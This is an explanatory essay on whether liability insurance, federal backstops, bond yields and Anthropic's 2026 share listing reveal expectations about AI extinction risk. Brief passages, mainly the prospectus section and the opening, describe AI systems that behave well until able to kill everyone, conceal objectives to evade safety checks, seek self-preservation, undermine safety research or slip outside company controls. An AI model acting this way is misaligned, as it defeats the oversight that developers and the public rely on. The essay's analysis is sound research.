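The objection about warning incidents seems the most serious. If an AI system behaved well until it was able to kill everyone, there would be no near misses to punish, so the damages would be zero. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide any incidents that did happen, and damages larger than the company could pay would add nothing to its incentives. Also, no market supplies the probability, so in the example somebody has to tell the jury that the ratio is 10,000 to one.

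### A federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a Price-Anderson scheme for AI, but wait for better data on losses before setting it up. Private insurance might cover the first $500 million or so, and an industry pool the next tens of billions, with the government covering losses beyond that. The government can borrow far more than any insurer, so it could compensate the survivors of a much larger disaster than an insurer could.

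Copying the nuclear operators' pool would be difficult. Nuclear operators can divide a charge among 95 reactors, but if six AI developers shared a $20 billion pool, each would owe over $3 billion, just after a disaster that had probably frightened investors away from all of them. Lawmakers would also have to define a catastrophic AI event precisely to help avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

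A government promise to pay does not by itself make developers more careful, and it may make them less careful. They also need to pay a fee that falls when the risk does. Under the nuclear scheme, the government set each plant's fee at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee.

Catastrophe bonds can put a market price on the larger losses. Investors hand over money in advance, receive high interest, and lose the money if a specified disaster happens. If they demanded four percentage points more than on a safe bond, they would presumably think the chance of the disaster was below 4% a year. Some researchers hope such bonds would gather private knowledge about AI's worst risks. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because developers know much more than investors and somebody would still have to pay for an expensive assessment before issuing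 a bond. These bonds also provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. They would fail completely for extinction, since investors who expect to die lose nothing extra by owning one.

A government backstop fails at the same point, because there would be no government left to pay and nobody to receive the money. Trout concedes this and suggests charging developers a fee before each large training run. That would work even for extinction, since developers would pay it while everyone is still alive. But the government would need an estimate of the risk, and Trout would get it by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them according to a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what the others will answer. The formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. If they expect 20% of the group to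 put the risk above 1%, and 35% do, those 35% earn more.

Under certain assumptions, an expert who believes that most of the others are honest earns the most by answering honestly. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents were independent, and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. This method could draw out what people inside the companies believe without making them reveal trade secrets, but it could not show whether they were right, and experts who all made the same mistake could still collect their rewards.

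## Bond yields and the arrival of transformative AI

Interest rates might reflect expectations of extinction that insurance premiums cannot, because people who expect the world to end have a reason to spend their money instead of saving it. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Real rates were low at the time, so either investors thought such AI was decades away or they were making a mistake that anyone could profit from.

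### Why doom and riches have the same effect

The prospect of great riches discourages saving much as the prospect of extinction does, because an extra dollar does more for people while they are still poor. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

- *r* is the real interest rate per year.
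- *ρ* is impatience, or how much people prefer money now to money in a year that they are sure to live to see.
- *δ* is the chance of extinction per year.
- *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter.
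- *σ* is the standard deviation of growth, which measures how uncertain people are about it.

The formula comes from pricing a bond with the discount factor M. Extinction makes M zero and growth makes it smaller, so both lower the bond's price and raise its yield. Uncertainty has the opposite effect because money is worth much more in a bad year than in a good one, and people who cannot tell which is coming save as a precaution.

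Suppose that ρ is 1% and γ is 2. The table shows the real interest rate under four sets of beliefs.

| What investors expect | δ | g | σ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0% | 1.5% | 2% | 3.9% |
| A 1% risk of extinction every year | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Growth half a point faster | 0% | 2.0% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Both, with growth much harder to predict | 1% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.9% |

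A 1% annual risk of extinction raises the rate by one percentage point, and so does half a point of extra growth. An observer who saw the yield rise from 3.9% to 4.9% could not tell which one investors expected. The last row shows a worse problem, because investors who expect both dangers and riches can produce the same yield as investors who expect neither.

Fear of a survivable catastrophe, however, should make people save more and so lower yields. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors had become either more or less afraid.

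### How high rates should have been

Chow and colleagues compared bond yields with researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Her figures implied a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise annual growth from 1.8% to 30%. On these assumptions, the thirty-year real interest rate should have been 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and in the autumn of 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond yielding −2.4%.

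This simple model gives too high a rate even without AI, so the three-point gap between its two results matters more than either level. The gap was much larger for people who expected AI sooner. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 should have added 13 points to the thirty-year rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 should have added 6.5. Real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never exceeded 5%.

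Raising the assumed chance that AI would kill everyone from zero to 100% increased the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors who were sure that AI would be harmless would thus have produced almost the same yield as investors who were sure that it would be fatal, provided they agreed on when it would arrive.

Real interest rates have risen since the start of the decade, though AI may not be the reason. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their estimates rose by about one percentage point between the lows of 2020 and 2021 and the end of 2025. Most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why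 Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

AI companies' spending suggests higher expectations for AI than bond yields do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which this investment implies a productivity boost of 170%, though that figure is too high if the companies are overbuilding. Interest rates rise only moderately in the model, because people who are unsure whether a boom will come save heavily as a precaution. A large chance of transformative AI therefore need not produce the very high rates that Chow and colleagues calculated.

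### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Cowen's "third law" is that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow and colleagues blame this on bad measurement. Most older studies estimated real rates by subtracting a guess about inflation, based on recent inflation, from an ordinary bond yield. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) instead uses inflation-linked bonds where they exist. For a larger sample, drawn from data on 89 countries, it subtracts professional forecasters' predictions of inflation and adjusts for the risk of government default.

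When forecasters raised their prediction of a country's growth over ten years by one percentage point, its real interest rate tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 point, or about half a point on average. The relationship was positive in every version of the test, but changes in expected growth accounted for a tenth or less of the changes in interest rates. According to the economists Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 revision of the paper finds that real rates also rise with the growth that countries later achieve.

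Taken literally, these results put γ at about 0.5 instead of 2. Half a point of extra growth would then raise the real rate by only a quarter of a point, which other news could easily hide. A jump to 30% growth would still add about 14 points. Errors in the surveys probably make the estimate of γ too low. Another problem is that the main results leave out every case in which forecasters changed their prediction by more than half a point between surveys. Chow and colleagues report that including these cases changes little, but sudden large revisions are the closest thing in the data to the arrival of transformative AI.

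Nobody has run the same test for extinction, because no record exists of how the risk has changed. The nearest evidence comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. After a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about sixty years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Like the surveys on fear of nuclear war, this evidence supports the idea that people plan less for a future they do not expect to see. But a patient with a genetic test result has much better information than an investor reading about AI.

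Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, people soon have enough of them and extra money loses its value. But AI might also invent things that people want badly and cannot yet buy, such as a treatment for ageing. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep money valuable however rich people become, in which case they have no reason to spend it early. Interest rates would then rise only if people feared extinction, not because they expected to be richer.

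### Thirty model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it helps to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers thirty dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields fell around model releases, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if each release made investors expect more growth or more danger. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders had already tried some of the models. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-4.5 a week early.

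Because releases can impress or disappoint people, Andrews and Farboodi sorted them using Metaculus, a website where the public posts forecasts without betting money. They used forecasts of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, handle robotic tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. The typical forecast date moved earlier around the time of seventeen releases and later around the time of thirteen. Yields fell clearly around the seventeen, while the changes around the other thirteen were small enough to be chance.

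Thirty dates are a small sample, and bond prices also react to inflation figures, bank failures and elections. To test whether the falls were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew thousands of sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and counted how often these produced changes as large as the real ones. This method assumes that releases do not cluster, but one company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. So they also kept the true dates and shifted the yield series forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. Finally, they tested whether yields fell most around the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most.

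The table shows how likely a result at least as strong would be if releases had no connection with yields. These probabilities are adjusted for the number of bonds tested, because testing many bonds makes a strong result more likely to occur by chance.

| Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All releases, shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
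| "Faster" releases, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| "Faster" releases, shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| "Slower" releases, random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Size of yield change against size of forecast change | 0.3% | 44.1% |

The evidence is good over six weeks in total and much weaker over twelve, as one would expect if the longer period included more unrelated news. No single release accounts for the result, because yields still fall around the "faster" releases when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any three. With some combinations left out, however, the fall is no longer statistically significant.

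Christensen and Rudebusch used windows of only three days, which leave less room for other news, and they also found falls. Over 26 releases up to September 2025, their four estimates of the natural rate dropped by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about 1 per release. The ten-year real yield fell by about 4 per release. The difference suggests that much of the fall came from the extra return that investors demand for holding long bonds, and less of it from lower expected interest rates. (They also changed one date, moving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024.)

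### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi then asked how much investors' beliefs would have to change to produce these falls. They used forward rates, which investors can lock in today for a period starting in the future, and chose periods starting in ten years, by which time AI should be affecting growth. Uncertainty about long-run growth accumulates, so a change in that uncertainty would move forward rates more for distant years than for near ones, tilting the curve. A change in expected growth or in the chance of an extreme outcome would move the whole curve up or down.

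On average, the yield curve moved down by 0.098 percentage points around a release, relative to other dates, and its slope barely changed. That seems to rule out greater uncertainty about growth as the main cause. With γ at 2, the fall could mean that investors expected 0.049 points less growth a year, or that they lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a combination of them would also fit.

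Both figures imply large totals when multiplied by thirty. On the first reading, the releases together would have lowered expected growth by 1.47 points a year, most of a rich country's normal growth. If γ is 0.5, the loss is almost 6 points, which is absurd. The other reading requires the annual chance of an extreme outcome to have fallen by a total of 2.93 points. Unless news between the releases kept pushing that chance back up, investors in November 2022 must have thought it was at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over thirty years. But the thirty-year real rate was then only about 1.6%, so the other parts of the formula would have had to be negative in total. Comparing ordinary with inflation-linked bonds also indicates that a lower chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation.

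Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same pattern. When the first version of the paper came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". The 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously, because otherwise a new chatbot would hardly affect government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi have the better argument about whether investors care. It is much harder to tell what investors expect, because the same change in yields could reflect opposite expectations, depending on the explanation.

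### Other reasons for yields to fall

The finance professor Hanno Lustig and his coauthors Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that good news about AI makes government debt safer, because faster economic growth raises tax revenue but not most spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, the American government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Lustig and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower its yields by about 70 basis points (a note to the same article gives 101). Using the 70-basis-point figure, a fall of 9 basis points would mean that investors expected about 0.013 points more growth.

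Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American government default hardly moved around most releases. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Kung and Paron and Lustig attribute the fall mainly to lower inflation and a smaller premium on long bonds, not to a lower risk of default. Yields on inflation-linked bonds and company bonds also fell, as did estimates of the natural rate, which exclude the premium, and this is stronger evidence against the explanation. Safer government debt may therefore explain part of the fall. The explanation also requires Congress not to repeat what it did in 2001 and 2003, when it spent a windfall on tax cuts.

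Yields could also fall if AI shifts income from workers to shareholders. Suppose it doubles profits and cuts wages. Workers then expect to be poorer and want to save, and if they are the ones who buy safe bonds, their saving pushes the yield down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) modelled households competing to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates rose to between 10% and 16%. Both models rest on reasonable assumptions, so theory does little to settle whether yields would rise or fall.

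Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones, so if the gains from AI go mainly to the rich, total saving rises and interest rates fall. In his account, this can happen even if workers don't become poorer. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in 2023 but thought it mattered less, because the wealthiest people have the most influence on bond prices and should want to spend some of the money early if they expect to become extremely rich. The two accounts differ on whether the very rich spend in anticipation or keep saving, and the evidence that they save a large share of their income favours Caballero's.

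Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will borrow to invest in it. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

None of these accounts distinguishes between kinds of AI progress. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) separates closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields on thirty-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the 24 closed releases in the sample and rose by 11 to 15 basis points around the 23 open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

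The two kinds of model use much the same technology, so a general belief that AI will speed up growth, or kill everyone, should move yields in the same direction for both. Safer government debt doesn't easily explain a difference either, since the Treasury can tax growth from both kinds. Who gets the money is a better explanation. Closed models may enrich the shareholders of a few companies, who save, while open ones may lead thousands of firms to borrow to build their own systems. Björkegren mentions both possibilities without choosing one.

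The result is tentative because, in some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than either change alone. Björkegren also found no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. They in turn added fourteen releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open, and still found falls around the "faster" releases, though with weaker statistical support.

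### Profiting from other people's change of mind

Bond yields can reflect what pessimists know only if pessimists trade on it. Cowen challenged them to buy put options, but these would expire worthless if AI caused a boom first, as many pessimists expect.

Chow and colleagues proposed a bet that seems to avoid this problem. If investors come to expect either a boom or extinction, long-term interest rates should rise and bond prices should fall, so a pessimist can sell borrowed government bonds and buy them back at a lower price. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he made such a bet. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund of long inflation-linked bonds would lose 60% if rates rose by three points. The true figure is nearer 45%, because each further rise cuts a percentage from an already lower price, but the profit would still be very large. They put the possible gain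 across the whole US government debt market at about $1 trillion.

Yields fell on average around impressive model releases, so a trader who foresaw the releases and made this bet before each one would have lost money, despite being right about AI. When the yield on a twenty-year bond falls by ten basis points, its price rises by about 2%, and a trader who has sold it short loses that much. To profit, the trader also had to predict how other investors would react, and the standard theory gave the wrong prediction.

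Another difficulty is that the bet may take years to pay off. Commenters on Chow and colleagues' post compared it with the start of the covid pandemic. Some of them were preparing for lockdowns in early February 2020, and the stock market began to crash on 20 February. Worried people who had bought put options made large profits within weeks. Someone worried about AI may have to wait ten years, and one commenter described the likely reward as a fortune with three years of normal life left to spend it in. Another pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, where some staff read about AI risk, does not make bets on interest rates that take years to pay.

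A third commenter doubted that bond prices reflected any knowledge about transformative AI. In this view, hardly any traders had estimated its probability, so low yields in 2023 were not a forecast. Others answered that AI was already well known and that investors who ignored it were passing up large profits. The falls in yields since then slightly favour this reply, since they suggest that at least some investors now connect AI with government bonds.

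The bet fails completely if AI kills everyone without warning, because other investors never have time to change their minds. Chow and colleagues concede this, but they think it requires both a very sudden takeover and a lot of doubt about how quickly investors notice things. Many pessimists do expect a very sudden takeover. The doubt about investors is also more plausible than it sounds, because they could notice the danger and still buy bonds, as they did around the impressive releases.

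### Borrowing and spending

A pessimist who borrows money and spends it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year. If this person borrows $10 for a year at zero interest, the expected repayment is $5. Borrowing remains attractive at any interest rate below 100%. This holds whether extinction comes slowly or overnight. The money could pay for parties, or for research on AI safety, which might reduce the risk.

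The example works well because the risk is high. Suppose a charity puts the risk at 3% a year and wants to borrow $1 million for twenty years, repaying everything at the end. By its own estimate, there is a 54% chance that anyone will be alive to repay the loan.

| Real interest rate | Repayment if humanity survives | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.49 million | $0.81 million |
| 5% | $2.65 million | $1.44 million |

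The charity breaks even on the loan at an interest rate of about 3.1%, so it gains at 2% and loses at 5%. Governments could borrow below the break-even rate in 2023, but a lender would charge a charity or a household more, especially one that had already spent the money and had no collateral. Someone who puts the risk at 10% a year would gain from borrowing at up to about 11%, but lenders also limit how much they lend, usually according to the borrower's income.

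People who cannot borrow can still stop saving. For example, an AI researcher who expected extinction within ten years might spend $500,000 they would otherwise have saved for retirement. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt when Chow and colleagues wrote.

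## Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Three and a half weeks earlier, it had warned buyers that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and they still paid more than the company had planned to ask. The price they paid is good evidence of what they thought of Anthropic as a business. It is almost no evidence of how likely they thought extinction was, even though an AI company's share price might seem a more direct measure of what investors expect from AI than government bond yields, which many other things also move.

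### The warning in the prospectus

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. SpaceX, a rival that had listed in June, had 38 pages of them. Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Nolan reports that the company also acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern.

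The prospectus is fairly specific about how developers could lose control of AI systems. Increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because their goals differ from their developers' or because they try to preserve themselves. Claude already writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into the training of later models, or end up outside the company's controls. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

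The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought even this was too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, investors were funding the process that most worries some of the company's staff.

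### Estimates from inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and several Anthropic employees then spoke up. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed Coxon and put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger said current models posed little risk and the danger would come from AI systems that help build more capable successors. Samuel Marks, another research leader, speaking for himself, said the people building AI think it could wipe out humanity, and that companies carry on partly because of commercial pressure.

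These people work together and read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Their figures also cover different periods, since Amodei's has no end date. Still, they know more about unreleased models than almost any investor. Anthropic answered Coxon by pointing to its safeguards and its testing for dangerous capabilities. Others suspected a sales pitch, and the British politician Darren Jones wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of AI companies' stock market listings.

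### How much investors paid

Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. The company instead offered 980 million at $83, which raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their right to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Anthropic (2026) gives the combined total as $119.5 billion.

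The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day on worries about the outlook for AI.

News reports of the company's value at that close differed by almost half a trillion dollars. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used a figure that fits the number of shares in existence. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the value at about $1.75 trillion, which fits a "fully diluted" count. This count adds shares that Anthropic has not yet issued but may have to, such as those it owes to employees and those that Amazon can claim in exchange for its loans to the company. The share counts below come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear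 Advisors, 2026), which took them from the final prospectus.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, excluding those in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion | $1.20 trillion |
| All outstanding | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| All outstanding, plus the banks' extra shares | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion | $1.30 trillion |
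| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

### Why the chance of extinction cancels out

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satire published in the week of Coxon's resignation, joked that the company's lawyers would want to keep investors from thinking of the word "terminal". Andrews and Farboodi address the title's question seriously in their paper on bond yields, where they show that the chance of extinction does not affect the relative price of two assets that pay out at the same time.

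The proof takes two lines. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives until the assets pay. The discount factor M is zero after extinction, so only the surviving states count:

Price of a share = s × E[M × share's payment, given survival]

Price of a bond = s × E[M × bond's payment, given survival]

Dividing the first line by the second removes *s*. Suppose a share would be worth 100 and a bond 50 if there were no risk of extinction.

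| Chance of extinction | Share | Bond | Share divided by bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 2 |

An investor who believes the third row has no more reason to swap shares for bonds than one who believes the first. Share and bond prices both fall, but an outsider who sees a share at 80 cannot tell whether investors fear extinction or expect lower profits. The fall in bond prices raises yields, which are hard to interpret for the same reasons as they were around model releases.

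The result assumes that the survivors' prospects stay the same, but news about dangerous AI would probably change them. Suppose investors learn that AI can now improve itself. They raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from zero to 20%, but they also expect a share in the company creating the danger to be worth 150 instead of 100 if everyone lives. The share price rises to 120, and if the bond falls to 40 as before, the ratio goes from 2 to 3. If investors instead expect the news to bring strict regulation that cuts the share's value to 90 if everyone lives, the share price falls to 72 and the ratio to 1.8. In both cases the ratio changes because investors have changed what they expect a share to be worth if everyone lives. The 20% chance of extinction still cancels because it lowers both prices by the same proportion.

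The effect of extinction risk on a company's share price also depends on when its profits will arrive. A 2% chance of extinction every year reduces the value of a payment due next year by 2% and that of a payment due in thirty years by 45%. At its first close, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so much of its value must come from profits that are still many years away. Fear of extinction should therefore hurt its shares more than those of a company that earns most of its profits soon. A rise in interest rates has the same effect, which makes it hard to measure the fear this way.

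### Losses that shareholders would live to see

The share price can reflect other risks in the prospectus, which would cost shareholders money but not kill them. Anthropic warned that a serious accident involving any company's AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models had not caused the accident. A few large customers provide much of its revenue, so losing one would hurt the business. The company is also fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label it a security risk, which could lead customers to delay purchases. Lawsuits after an accident would also cost the company money, particularly since insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

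Professional investors seem to think of AI accidents mainly as an operational risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes describes models going rogue as a real investment risk, but "less as a science-fiction ‘rogue AI’ problem" than as an operational one that grows as AI agents gain more autonomy and access to real systems.

Even this part of the price is hard to isolate. If buyers saw a 5% chance of an accident that would halve Anthropic's value, the shares should be 2.5% cheaper, a discount of about $32 billion. On the first day, the company's outstanding shares lost roughly $190 billion in value between the opening trade and the close, without any reported accident. And if an accident would halve the company's value, the discount would be the same whether it killed ten people or ten million.

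A lower share price might still have slowed Anthropic down by reducing the money it raised. Had investors paid 20% less per share, the company would have received about $18 billion less from the public offering. But investors could not have forced it to be more careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a trust without a financial stake can choose most of the directors. The directors must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects. This arrangement is meant to protect outsiders from the shareholders. It relies on the judgement of the founders and trustees, and gives the share price little role.

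### Prices before and after the September warnings

Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so there is no share price to check for a fall when Coxon resigned. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of the company, but their share prices also depend on shopping, advertising and much else.

The offer price can be roughly compared with what investors had expected. Gerut (2026) reported in mid-August that some of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at a value of $2 trillion or more. The offer price in November implied about $1.5 trillion, on the fully diluted share count that the backers were probably using. There are more ordinary explanations for this fall of a quarter than the extinction warnings from the company's own researchers that preceded it. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September, and American share prices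 were falling by the time of the listing. Banks also tend to set offer prices low so that the shares sell. The first trade on 19 November valued the company at $2.01 trillion, in line with what those backers had expected.

News about revenue had a more visible effect. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, but growth had slowed. Before the company listed, people could bet on its value in prediction markets, and Mowshowitz estimates from those markets that the revenue news lowered the company's value by about 4%.

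### Buying AI shares out of fear

People who are afraid of AI may even have a reason to buy its shares. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy larger but leaves the typical household poorer, because the gains go to the owners of AI. The household would like to own a piece of every AI company in advance, but founders and early investors hold much of that wealth and some of the companies do not exist yet. It buys listed AI shares as partial insurance, which pushes up their price. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. He says in the preface that one of its propositions, about when households would want to block AI, is wrong as written.)

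In the main example in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), the leap raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. With γ at 4, a dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI companies grow to 3.2 times their former level, and those from other companies to only 1.2 times, so AI shares pay best when the household most needs the money. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares 13.3 times.

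Chen also lets some of these leaps end in extinction. When a fifth of them kill everyone, the price of AI shares relative to other shares falls from 2.0 to 1.7. This does not necessarily contradict Andrews and Farboodi, because Chen keeps the total chance of a leap at 1% a year, so adding extinction makes displacement less likely and changes the survivors' prospects. A fairer comparison keeps the chance of a survivable leap at 0.8% a year.

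| Survivable leap, per year | Extinction, per year | AI shares (price ÷ dividend) | Other shares (price ÷ dividend) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Between the last two rows the annual risk of extinction rises from nothing to 0.2%. Both prices drop slightly and the ratio hardly changes, as Andrews and Farboodi's result predicts. (AI shares lose a little more because more of their value lies in distant years.)

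There is little evidence that investors buy AI shares for this reason. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but higher earnings explain part of that. The model is still a useful warning against assuming that high AI share prices mean investors are calm, because in it a greater fear of losing one's livelihood to AI makes AI shares more expensive.

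### Which AI risks affect share returns

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether fear of AI affects stock returns across many companies. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025, used software to sort them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. Four kinds had enough coverage for a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in each measure. If investors dislike exposure to one of these risks, they should demand a higher return from the companies most exposed to it.

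Only coverage of misinformation showed a consistent effect, which held in all thirty versions of the test. The shares that rose most with this coverage earned about half a percentage point a month more than those that rose least, after allowing for other known influences on returns. The effect may have little to do with false information. Coverage peaked around political events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders, and Shen concludes that investors were responding to how clear AI policy had become.

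This result does not show that investors ignore the danger of losing control of AI. Shen never tested that danger, because the category it belongs to, AI system safety, did not produce a usable measure. The articles also end nine months before Coxon resigned. And the method compares companies with each other, so it could show whether investors expect a frightening incident to hurt some companies more than others, but not whether they fear extinction, which threatens every company in the sample. The ratio of a share to a bond has the same limitation.

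### Did buyers reject the warning?

The simplest interpretation of the listing is that investors read the warning and did not believe it. Anthropic's staff had published their estimates two months earlier, yet the company still raised its price above the planned range. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, cites reports that investors ordered six times as many shares as were on offer. Buyers would have behaved this way if they thought the talk of extinction was marketing.

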